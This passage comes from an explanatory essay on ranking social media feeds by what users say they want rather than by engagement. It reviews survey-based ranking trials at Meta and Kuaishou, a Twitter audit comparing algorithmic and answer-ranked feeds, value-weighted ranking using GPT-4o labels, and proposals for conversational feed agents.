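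Someone has to decide how much weight to give the survey answers, because the survey results don't determine it. The effects may be largest where engagement is most misleading. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that the review cites.

Companies also pursue objectives outside the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the formula from the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature after a week or two of testing, the measures a team uses to judge its own work over six to twelve months, and company-wide goals such as the number of people active each day. A platform can put a survey prediction into its formula and still reject any version of the formula that reduces visits. Staff may have personal reasons to reject such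 versions, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that in many cases companies tie employees' performance metrics to engagement.

### Inferring value without a survey

Survey data is scarce because it depends on users answering questions. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose using the abundant data on behaviour to estimate how much evidence each behaviour gives that a person valued an item. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and rank items by the probability of a yes given everything the user did. To give this variable a meaning, they assume how one behaviour, which they call the anchor, relates to value. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a tweet they value.

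A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one button can calibrate the other signals. Suppose that users value half of their notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 1% of all notifications. They must then press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value. Suppose also that they press it on 0.2% of the notifications that led to a reply. If they press it on 2% of the unvalued notifications in this group too, then a tenth of the group is unvalued, and a notification that led to a reply has a 90% chance of being valued.

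That assumption is often false. People tend to open a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it, so they press the button more often on tweets they have opened. If they pressed it on 3% of these, the same arithmetic would put the chance that they did not value an opened tweet at 150%. Similarly, when the researchers fitted a simple model to three days of Twitter notifications, nearly all of its estimates of value were below zero.

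They solved the problem with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. Their network accounts for how clicking on or opening a notification changes the chance of pressing the button. The estimates then became plausible. From an assumed starting point of 50%, the probability that the user valued the tweet rose to 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply. The model also distinguished combinations of actions that a weighted sum cannot. When a user stayed in the app for a long time, the chance that they valued the tweet was 91% if they had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked from inside the app, presumably because they were already there and might have stayed anyway.

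These figures depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. For one step of the estimate, the researchers assumed that users valued half of the notifications Twitter's algorithm had chosen and none of those it had sent at random. They call this method heuristic and advise care in using it. The 93% for replies is especially doubtful because the anchor, "See less often", can only correct for annoyance that people express by pressing it. The researchers mention that people may reply because they are angry, and X's former head of product later blamed predicted replies for much of the platform's ragebait. If someone writes an angry reply and does not press "See less often", the reply still counts as evidence that people value what they reply to.

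Milli and colleagues declined to evaluate their measure by engagement, arguing that higher engagement would not validate a measure meant to differ from it. They recommend checks such as interviewing users about why they press a button, comparing the estimates with survey answers about value, and tracking whether more people complain or leave once the platform ranks by the measure. They tested only whether the estimated relationships between behaviours and value looked sensible.

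Kuaishou's researchers, by contrast, treated the link between answers and engagement as evidence for their questionnaire: "satisfied" answers came with more engagement than usual and "dissatisfied" answers with less. Some agreement is reassuring, since answers unrelated to behaviour might be random tapping. But if the two agreed completely, the questionnaire would add nothing to the engagement data.

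### Choosing a question because it predicts return visits

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta wanted a survey question about a single video whose answer would predict whether the user came back to the platform. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they tried three questions on different samples of users in 18 countries and received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One was whether the video had been worth the user's time, and another was how far it matched their interests. The third, which they call Retentive Relevance, was how likely the user was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this".

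The researchers then built a model to predict whether each person would watch videos on the platform the next day. It used 28 days of the person's history, their activity on the day of the survey, information about the video and basic facts about the user. They checked how much better it performed when it also had the survey answer:

| Information available to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
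|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among users with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

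It is not very surprising that people who say they will return usually do. Their answers may also reflect the person more than the video. Someone who is fond of the app might say "very likely" after almost any video. That answer would predict their return, but showing them more such videos would not make it likelier. The researchers controlled for past activity, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. An experiment that changes the feed is better evidence.

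For the experiment they needed predictions instead of answers. They trained another model to estimate the probability p that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video, and used it to adjust the existing ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score unchanged.

They chose the thresholds according to how often the predictions are right. About 80% of videos above 0.76 would get a positive answer, and about 60% of those below 0.38 would get a negative one. Leaving neutral answers aside, users would have rated about four in ten demoted videos favourably. The demotion grows as p falls, so videos just under the threshold lose little.

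The paper describes α and β only as tunable. Suppose that α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, and that three videos have these invented scores:

| Video | Existing score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rant insulting people who vote as the user does | 0.70 | 0.50 | none | 0.70 |
| A clip with a misleading title | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.30) = −0.04 | 0.56 |
| An explanation of a new rent law | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.58 |

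The explanation overtakes the misleading clip, but the rant stays first because its p of 0.50 is in the range where the formula leaves scores unchanged. With these settings, the rant would lose first place only if its p fell below 0.14. A larger boost or demotion would give the survey more influence, but in this form the survey corrects an engagement ranking without replacing it.

Meta ran the adjusted ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. The increase is statistically significant, but it could be close to nothing. The effects on unwanted content were larger: reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. (The paper's table heads these figures as percentage changes, while its text calls them percentage points. The first reading makes more sense for sessions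 per user, which is not itself a percentage.)

Several things could explain why prediction improved by five points but sessions rose by only 0.030%. The live system only nudged the ranking, which is a small change to a feed. It also relied on predicted answers, whereas the 83% figure depended on real ones. Bakhshi and colleagues emphasise that the answers share little information with engagement signals, which makes them worth collecting. But their model predicts the answers partly from engagement data, so the new information in the answers may be the hardest part to predict.

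Ranking by the answers to a question might improve retention even if those answers don't predict next-day visits. The question about interests added nothing significant in this comparison, but Meta uses exactly the same wording for Reels and says that ranking by the answers improved retention there. The 2024 industry review identified no clear public evidence of a link between survey models and long-term retention. Several platforms had reported privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with it, though others had not. The trials at Meta and Kuaishou now provide some public evidence, but the two with published durations lasted only one and two weeks.

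### The five questions applied to surveys

Users who answer "was this worth your time?" are making a judgement, which tells us more than a click. Users who answer the question about returning are predicting their own behaviour. That question best predicted retention, but it also requires the least evaluation of the video. Someone who thinks they spend far too long on an app can honestly say that they are very likely to return to it. Many participants in the screen-time experiment that Brown cites might have given that answer about the apps they were trying to use less.

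When a user answers a survey question, the judgement is their own, but the score for nearly every post in the feed is an estimate based on other people's answers and on how this user and others have behaved. The company also chooses the question, and this matters a good deal if it tried several wordings to find the one that supported what it already wanted to do.

The tenant who buys a flat would probably say at once that posts about rent were no longer worth their time, if the platform asked. But on Kuaishou's figures, a person who watches 200 videos a day would answer a survey about once every 50 days at most, and few of those surveys would concern rent. Between surveys, the model keeps predicting from habits that have not changed. A button for dismissing posts can partly make up for this because it is always available. When Facebook used such dismissals to predict which posts people would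 dislike, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%.

Surveys do worst on the test of whether the platform would keep the measure if it stopped raising retention. Retentive Relevance has the form of a stated preference, but its purpose is retention. The researchers judged three survey questions by how well the answers predicted return visits. If "worth your time" had been much better at identifying what users had reason to watch, the comparison would not have shown it. By Klenk's standard, a platform that chooses its question this way is still looking for whatever brings people back.

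Meta's researchers could reply that users and the platform both gain. They argue that ranking by stated intent aligns user experience with growth, and in their trial people reported and dismissed fewer videos while returning slightly more often. Stray made a similar but more general point to Hendrix: people who keep coming back to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That may well be true of most users on most days, but the argument is weakest for people who keep returning against their better judgement. A 14-day trial that counts sessions cannot distinguish them from satisfied users. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects".

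Facebook's continued use of "worth your time" is some evidence on the other side, since Meta's comparison found that the answers did not help predict next-day visits. But Meta may expect the question to help retention over a longer period, or may value its effect on misinformation. Using it in the ranking formula therefore does not show that Meta would accept a lasting loss of visits to keep it.

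It is hard to judge from such short trials how well surveys would work as a long-term ranking objective, because creators have had little time to adapt. Random sampling makes surveys harder to manipulate than likes or reports, because an organised group cannot choose to receive the questionnaire. The models that predict survey answers for the rest of the feed are easier to manipulate. Meta's model uses predicted engagement as an input, so creators could raise the predicted answer by attracting the likes and shares that usually accompany satisfaction, even if users are not satisfied.

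## What changes in a feed ranked by what users say they want

The trials at Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou added predicted survey answers to rankings that engagement still dominated, so they show little about what a feed would contain if users' answers decided the order. Milli and colleagues built such a feed on a small scale in February 2023, as part of an audit of Twitter. They asked each participant about every tweet, so they didn't need to predict anyone's answers.

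### What Twitter's algorithm added

The researchers recruited American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people take paid studies. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and visit Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, covering the page while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then spent about half an hour answering questions about all these tweets, mixed in random order. 806 people took part, some up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

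For each tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author seemed, and how much the tweet made them feel those same emotions. If they considered the tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right, judged whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Finally, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

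Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They report most differences in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how much chronological feeds vary between participants. The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the opposing side (0.24 SD), and made participants feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD). Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

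The researchers expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the algorithm's tweets, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back, and people should be more likely to return if they feel good. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants wanted 65% of the algorithm's tweets and 63% of the chronological ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Among political tweets, they wanted 56% of the algorithm's and rejected 22%, compared with 60% and 16% of the chronological ones. Engagement was therefore a slightly better guide than recency to what people said they wanted, except for political tweets, where it was worse. Epstein and colleagues later compared X feeds with users' personal values and also found a mismatch.

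Some of the extra rejections of political tweets may have been reactions to the other side's views rather than to the angry tone. Left-leaning participants made up 77% of the sample, and the algorithm doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets they saw, from 8% to 16%.

The audit's results may also partly reflect things other than engagement ranking. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, wrote about 8% of the tweets in the algorithmic feeds, where he appeared 1,387 times, compared with 151 times in the chronological feeds. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The chronological feed is also a skewed baseline because it favours accounts that post constantly. The news agency Reuters appeared in it most often.

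### A feed built from the answers

In a further analysis that they had not preregistered, Milli and colleagues gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no". Each participant's new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the roughly twenty they had rated, with ties broken at random. A variant subtracted half a point from any tweet labelled hostile to the opposing side. This penalty only breaks ties between tweets that got the same answer, because a hostile tweet the user wants scores 0.5, which is below other wanted tweets but above any tweet the user is indifferent to.

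The table gives the difference between each feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by answers | Ranked by answers, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
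| Feelings about political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking by users' answers removed most of the anger, partisanship and hostility that the algorithm had added, although the feed was still slightly angrier than a chronological one. Readers' feelings about their political opponents improved much less, and the difference from the algorithm's feed was not statistically significant. Tweets that participants did not consider political count as zero for partisanship and hostility, so a feed can also score better on these two measures by showing fewer political tweets.

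Nearly all of the fall in average hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, and nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. The hostility score also counts attacks on the reader's opponents, but these hardly changed, making up 34% of political tweets in the algorithm's feed and 33% in the feed ranked by answers. The feed ranked by answers had a larger share of political tweets that agreed with the reader, and a smaller share that disagreed, than either the algorithm's feed or the chronological feed.

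The tie-breaking variant cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political tweets while satisfying participants' stated wishes just as well. Participants had said "yes" to nearly two-thirds of the tweets they saw, so many had more wanted tweets than the ten places could hold. The variant could therefore replace attacks they wanted with other tweets they had rated just as highly, though a question with only three options may have missed differences in preference. The half-point penalty reflects the researchers' view of what a feed should contain rather than anything users requested.

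This test of ranking by answers was unrealistically favourable in one way, because the researchers used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to rely on rough predictions of them. But the test may also have been too harsh, because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, and the algorithm had picked half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents, but there may have been few of those to choose from.

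The audit can't show whether people would have come back to the new feed or grown bored with it, because participants only rated tweets one at a time and never used the feed itself. People also had no reason yet to write tweets designed to get a "yes". Small changes in feeling may not add up over time. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months and found no significant effect on affective polarization. This is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The audit's participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

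### Young adults as feed designers

The audit recorded what people thought of tweets but not why. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Do Won Kim, Cody Buntain and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia asked a much smaller group to arrange a whole feed and explain their choices.

The researchers gave people one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts in a mock feed and react as they normally would. People then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such content in their ideal feed. To qualify for an interview, they had to engage with low-quality news but give that kind of post no more than one coin. This is a loose test of a gap between behaviour and stated wishes, because someone who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would give most of them one coin each. Of the 38 people who were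 otherwise eligible, 34 passed. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24, including eight Democrats and four Republicans.

In interviews lasting about an hour, each participant picked one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They explained which values should guide this person's feed. Then, thinking aloud, they ranked posts from a set of 15 and removed any they considered unsuitable. Participants most often mentioned accuracy and a balance of viewpoints. They also wanted to avoid inflammatory posts and include educational ones. Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy, while only five mentioned entertainment.

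These values often conflicted. One participant nearly removed a post for stirring up hostility between the parties, but hesitated because it was factually accurate. Another wanted the feed to be entertaining without people "throwing insults back and forth". A third put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't keep getting one kind of content. Participants also moved posts up because a friend of the invented user had liked them, which can be a good reason to read a post but has nothing to do with whether it is accurate or balanced.

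The finished feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement on Facebook. They resembled that engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as evenly as the engagement feed, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that ranking by stated preferences need not lead to echo chambers. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers had chosen the 15 posts to include sources from both sides, and the engagement feed was not personalised.

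Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and chose attention-grabbing posts. If a platform had asked these two which posts were worth showing, it would have recorded sincere answers that went against their values.

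### How far to trust the answers

The interviews are the best evidence in either study that stated preferences can express reasons for reading a post. When participants explained why a post should rank high, they mostly talked about its accuracy, its fairness or what a reader could learn from it, none of which a click records.

People may describe themselves as better than they are, and the curation study is quite exposed to this problem. Participants told a researcher what they valued and then ranked posts while the researcher watched, so a high-minded feed was the natural way to be consistent. Choosing for an invented user was meant to reduce the pressure, and Cunningham and colleagues note that survey researchers have long used indirect questions to avoid some kinds of biased answers. But it also changed the question from what the participant would like to see after work to what a young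 conservative ought to see, and people may well set a higher standard for somebody else's feed than for their own.

The desire to look good is a less convincing explanation of the Twitter audit's results. Participants who wanted to appear fair-minded would have said they wanted tweets from their opponents and didn't want attacks on them. Their answers instead produced a feed with fewer tweets from their opponents and about as many attacks on them. Since these answers didn't make participants look fair-minded, they were probably sincere.

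Sincere answers can still depend heavily on the question. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 511 people chosen to represent the US population, who believed that divisive content and moral outrage tend to go viral but should not. Yet a third of the political tweets in the feed built from the audit participants' answers attacked political opponents. The two studies asked different people, but the same person could honestly give both answers, perhaps without noticing that a tweet they enjoyed was divisive. The audit's question was also ambiguous. It asked about tweets "like" the one shown and named the author, so a "no" could refer to the subject, the tone or the author.

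Asking people at greater length doesn't clearly solve these problems. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview feed 40% of the time and the baseline 38% of the time. The interview led to stronger reactions, including both likes and dislikes, than a structured form that people filled in themselves. It seems to have helped some people a great deal, particularly those with distinctive preferences they hadn't managed to communicate otherwise, and to have worked poorly for others.

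Answers about single posts also cannot express some of what people want, such as balance, which is a property of a whole feed. A tenant may want to hear the landlords' case against a new rent law now and then, but answer "indifferent" to each post by a landlord because posts by tenants' groups are more useful. A system that ranks by those answers will show no posts by landlords, although the tenant never asked for that. This could partly explain why the Twitter audit found a tilt towards agreeable posts and the curation study did not. That is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways, but a platform could test it by asking users about a whole feed as well as about single posts.

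### Whether a preference for agreeable posts tracks reasons

If people favoured their own side only out of haste, asking them to stop and think should reduce the bias. Research on race and religion offers some support for this. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compared two Facebook algorithms. One ranks friends' posts in the News Feed, where people react fairly automatically, and the other suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. The News Feed was less likely to show white users their Black friends' posts, whereas the friend suggestions had no detectable bias. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the racial difference in the News Feed remained after the researchers allowed for how much users said they wanted to see each post. Ranking by what users said would therefore have reduced the bias.

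Asking users what they want made the feed more politically one-sided. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If they are right, a platform can't expect more reflective questions to make the feed balanced, and has to decide whether one-sidedness is a problem.

Some of the tweets that users turn down probably aren't worth their attention. The algorithm had selected many of the tweets in the pool for their power to provoke, and people rarely have a good reason to read an insult aimed at them. Users who turn those tweets down are making a sensible judgement, and the survey has recorded it correctly.

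People's tolerance of attacks on the other side is harder to defend. If participants had rejected insults because insults waste time, attacks on their opponents should have become rarer too, but these fell only from 34% to 33% of political tweets. Participants may find it unpleasant to be insulted but not to watch an opponent being insulted. That may be enough reason for tolerating these attacks among the participants who used Twitter mainly for fun, about half of the total, but it is a poor reason for the other third who mainly wanted to stay informed.

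Whether the survey has failed in such cases depends partly on the dispute about reasons that Graff describes. Suppose a well-informed partisan thinks it over and still wants to see the attacks. On one view, people have reason to do whatever they would want after deliberating well, so this person has a reason to see the attacks. On the other, some things are not worth anyone's attention, and the partisan is mistaken in wanting to see the attacks. The survey has recorded the preference accurately in both cases, and a better survey would only produce the same result more precisely.

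An answer that rests on a false belief is different. Someone who says "yes" to an accusation against a politician because they think it is true might say "no" on learning that it is false. Their first answer doesn't show what they would choose with adequate information, so it is a bad proxy for their considered preference, even if nobody is entitled to criticise that preference. The participants who couldn't tell reliable news sources from unreliable ones were in much the same position.

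A platform could find out how common each case is by correcting false claims, offering civil posts from the other side, and then asking people again what they want to see. If many changed their answers, the tilt would come largely from poor information and a poor selection of posts, and the platform could fix both without overriding anyone. If they still chose the attacks, the platform would need a justification other than users' own judgement to show fewer of them.

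## Ranking by values that users or societies declare

Surveys give a platform very few answers, each about a single post, so users can't use them to say they want a balanced feed. The platform can instead ask users once, in general terms, what they value, and have a language model rate how strongly each post expresses those values. The model can rate any post, including one nobody has seen yet, so the platform doesn't have to predict survey answers from past behaviour. A society could also declare values for everyone's feed, which might justify showing fewer attacks on political opponents, even to users who say they want to see them.

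### From a value to a ranking

Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues built such a system for X, which they describe in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They needed a list of values that was short enough for a control panel but covered most of what people care about, so they used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which are arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

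For each post, the language model GPT-4o receives the text, images and links, along with definitions of the 19 values and two posts that the researchers scored by hand. It returns a score from 0 to 6 for each value, where 6 means that the post expresses the value strongly and 0 means that it doesn't express the value or contradicts it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system then computes

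score = Σ (weight × value score), summed over the 19 values,

and sorts the posts by the result, keeping X's own order for ties. This has the same form as X's formula for engagement, but the user sets the weights, and the numbers being weighted describe the post instead of predicting what the user will do.

Suppose that a tenant gives equality a weight of 1, caring 0.5 and power −0.5, leaves the rest at zero, and that the model returns these invented scores:

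| Post | Equality | Caring | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slogan saying that everyone deserves a home | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| An explanation of a new rent law | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| An insult to people who vote as the user does | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The insult, which ranked first under X's 2023 weights, now ranks last. But the slogan ranks above the explanation, even though the tenant already agrees with the slogan and has much more to learn from the explanation. The formula rewards posts for expressing a value, whether or not they help anyone act on it. The scale also gives a post attacking equality a 0 for equality, the same score as a post on an unrelated subject, so the tenant can't use the equality slider to rank such attacks below unrelated posts.

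### Whether users recognise the result

In March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers took about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed, ranked them by one of that person's top values, and showed the first 20 beside the first 20 in X's order. Participants then chose the feed they thought had more content reflecting that value. Over four rounds, each with a different value and fresh posts, they were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring and 62.0% for independent action. For respect, which the system defines as not upsetting or harming others, participants did no better than chance, though only 17 comparisons involved it.

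In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could change all 19 sliders or only up to a limit of between one and five. Those who changed one slider recognised their own feed in 72.6% of trials, and those who changed several did so in 61.5%. Changing still more sliders made no significant further difference. If people guessed at random when they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they could actually tell in about 45% of trials after changing one slider and 23% after changing several.

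Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that several values are harder to keep in mind at once. The formula may also contribute, because a post can reach the top by expressing four values weakly, and no single value stands out in a feed of such posts.

People may also recognise a feed without wanting it, and the researchers note that only a longer study could show whether people would choose these feeds over X's own. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). Some of that gap is probably deliberate, since someone can value lawfulness without wanting to read about it every day. A platform that took its weights directly from a values questionnaire would miss this difference between what people value and what they want to read.

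### Disagreement about what a post expresses

The user chooses the weights, but a model labels the values in each post, and people disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) taught 1,079 Americans what the 19 values mean and then asked them to label posts from X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. All its raters agreed that it strongly expressed equality, but they disagreed substantially about humility, which some saw in the post because they read it as a reminder not to assume too much about others.

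For each post, the researchers compared two people's rankings of the 19 values by how strongly the post expressed them. The average correlation was 0.201, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o, without extra training, agreed with individuals less than they agreed with each other (0.165). The measure exaggerates disagreement because most posts express few values, so one small difference can reorder the whole list. The comparison between people and the model is still informative.

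This seems to conflict with Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' check of their own GPT-4o labels, which were closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were (an average error of 0.95 points against 1.07). The prompts and measures differed, and a model can also be near the average of a divided group without agreeing with many of its members. If half the raters see strong humility in a post and half see none, a score of 3 is close to the average but doesn't match any rater's view.

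A single label cannot match people who disagree with one another, though newer models may well label posts better than GPT-4o. Epstein and colleagues therefore trained a model on posts with high agreement and adjusted its labels for each person, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions. This raised the model's agreement with people to 0.334, higher than people's agreement with each other. The adjustment may also build in a bias, because for eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts.

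### What X amplifies

Personalised labels of this kind let researchers measure how well X's feed matches its users' values. In their study of 715 users, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Epstein and colleagues used each person's survey answers to rank the 19 values by priority. They then estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from an account participants followed would reach the "For You" feed. Finally, they correlated these estimates with the person's priorities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the algorithm most favoured what the person valued most, and −1 would mean the reverse.

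The average correlation was −0.150, with −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041, close to zero, for Republicans. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated with people's own at 0.302, with no difference between the parties. In a replication, the figure was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The gap between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that X's feed goes against everyone's values. The algorithm favoured posts expressing lawfulness, security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring and responsibility.

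The researchers attribute this to users arguing with posts. They recorded what participants did in the day after joining. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans. Because X weighted replies heavily, a Democrat who argued with a post may have received more posts like it, argued with those too, and received still more.

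This fits what X's former head of product said about angry replies, but Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested it causally. Their evidence about replies is also limited. They had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so if 6.8% of these were replies, they had only about 65 replies. Epstein told 404 Media that there might simply be more right-wing content on X.

The study is better evidence against rewarding replies than for ranking by declared values. Likes and reposts already matched people's values fairly well, so a platform could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight. A mismatch is also not always a fault, since someone who ranks tradition last among their values may still have a good reason to read that the council is closing the church next door.

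### Values chosen for a society

Even a feed that perfectly matched each user's values could make it harder for people with different values to live together. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) therefore ranked posts by a value they had chosen for society. A societal objective function scores posts on a concept that social scientists already measure in people. Theirs covers eight anti-democratic attitudes, including dislike of opposing partisans, support for political violence and general distrust. A rater scores each post from 1 to 3 on how far it would promote each attitude, and the feed puts the posts with the highest total scores at the bottom.

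In March 2023, 1,380 Democrats and Republicans took part in an experiment with a mock feed of 60 political Facebook posts, which two of the researchers had scored by hand. People who saw the feed ranked by these scores then rated their political opponents about five points warmer, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who saw an engagement-ranked feed. They were no less satisfied with the feed and did not spend significantly less time on it. GPT-4's scores correlated with the hand scores at 0.75, and a second experiment that used them produced an effect of about the same size.

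However, a chronological feed did just as well, with a difference of only 0.17 points. People who saw no feed at all were about eight points warmer than the engagement group. The experiment is good evidence that ranking political posts by engagement made people colder towards their opponents, at least for a few minutes, but it doesn't show that scoring posts for democratic attitudes works better than ignoring engagement. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept election results.

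The instructions to the model also show how much depends on interpretation. When scoring support for undemocratic practices, GPT-4 had to give a 2 to any post with partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if the post supported no such practice. To get a 3, a post had to contain support for such a practice, name-calling and emotion. The instructions did not cover a calm, polite argument for ignoring an election result. GPT-4's scores for this attitude agreed with the human raters' scores no more than chance would predict, although the overall scores agreed well.

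Someone also has to choose the values. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) compiled a catalogue for designers. They merged four existing lists, including one from BBC user research, and added some values of their own. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and media organisations, then rated and discussed the result. The catalogue gives examples of how to measure each value and how to change a product to promote it. The values often conflict; for instance, unlimited free expression can leave other users feeling threatened.

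A society could settle such conflicts with the methods of social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences. In the simplest form, each person assigns a number to every possible outcome, a formula combines these numbers into a single score for society, and the platform picks the ranking policy with the highest score. Stray and colleagues regard this as useful but not neutral, because someone must still decide what people vote on, whose votes count, and which rights a majority cannot override. Their example is a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. If research shows that the videos would harm this person, designers must still decide whether to refuse the request, even after adding up everyone's preferences.

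### Controls that few people use

Letting users choose for themselves avoids some of these problems, but only if they do so. In the industry review by Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms said that at most a few percent of users touched any ranking control beyond following accounts. According to Stray and colleagues, many people don't know that the controls exist or what they do, find them difficult, or see no point in them. Users often can't tell how much a setting will change, or for how long. Sometimes using a control persistently works better than stating clearly what one wants. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, ran test accounts on TikTok and found that the most effective way to reject a topic was the "Not Interested" button, which is hard to find in the interface. Once the accounts stopped pressing it, the unwanted topic came to dominate many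 of their feeds again.

Some companies are trying to make controls easier to find. Instagram's Your Algorithm feature lets users choose topics they want to see more or less of. In June 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, showed prototypes that open the feature with a gesture in the feed, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Topics are easier to understand than values, but Social Media Today's *Instagram extends your algorithm to the main feed* predicts that people who say they want this kind of control won't use it.

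Low use matters more for declared values than for surveys. A platform can predict survey answers for people who never gave any, but a values slider has no effect until someone moves it. If 3% of users set their weights, the platform must choose weights for the other 97% or infer them from behaviour. Weights it chooses would reflect the company's values, while inferred weights would share a flaw of engagement ranking, since people argue with posts they dislike. Because a setting needs to be made only once, a short questionnaire when people join could reach far more of them than a hidden menu. Stray and colleagues also suggest building feedback into things that people already do for social reasons. LinkedIn's "Insightful" reaction, for example, compliments the author and also gives the platform information about the post.

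### Agents that discuss the feed

Sliders can't express a wish such as "show me posts about security, but only in politics". Lazar and colleagues propose replacing them with a language-model agent, a program that talks with users about what they want to see, searches for it and explains its choices. It would need four parts:

- a written description of the user's preferences, and of relevant societal values, that the user can read and correct;
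- a record of what the user has already seen, including how varied it was;
- a way to find candidate posts, on one platform or across the web;
- a model that combines all this into a ranking.

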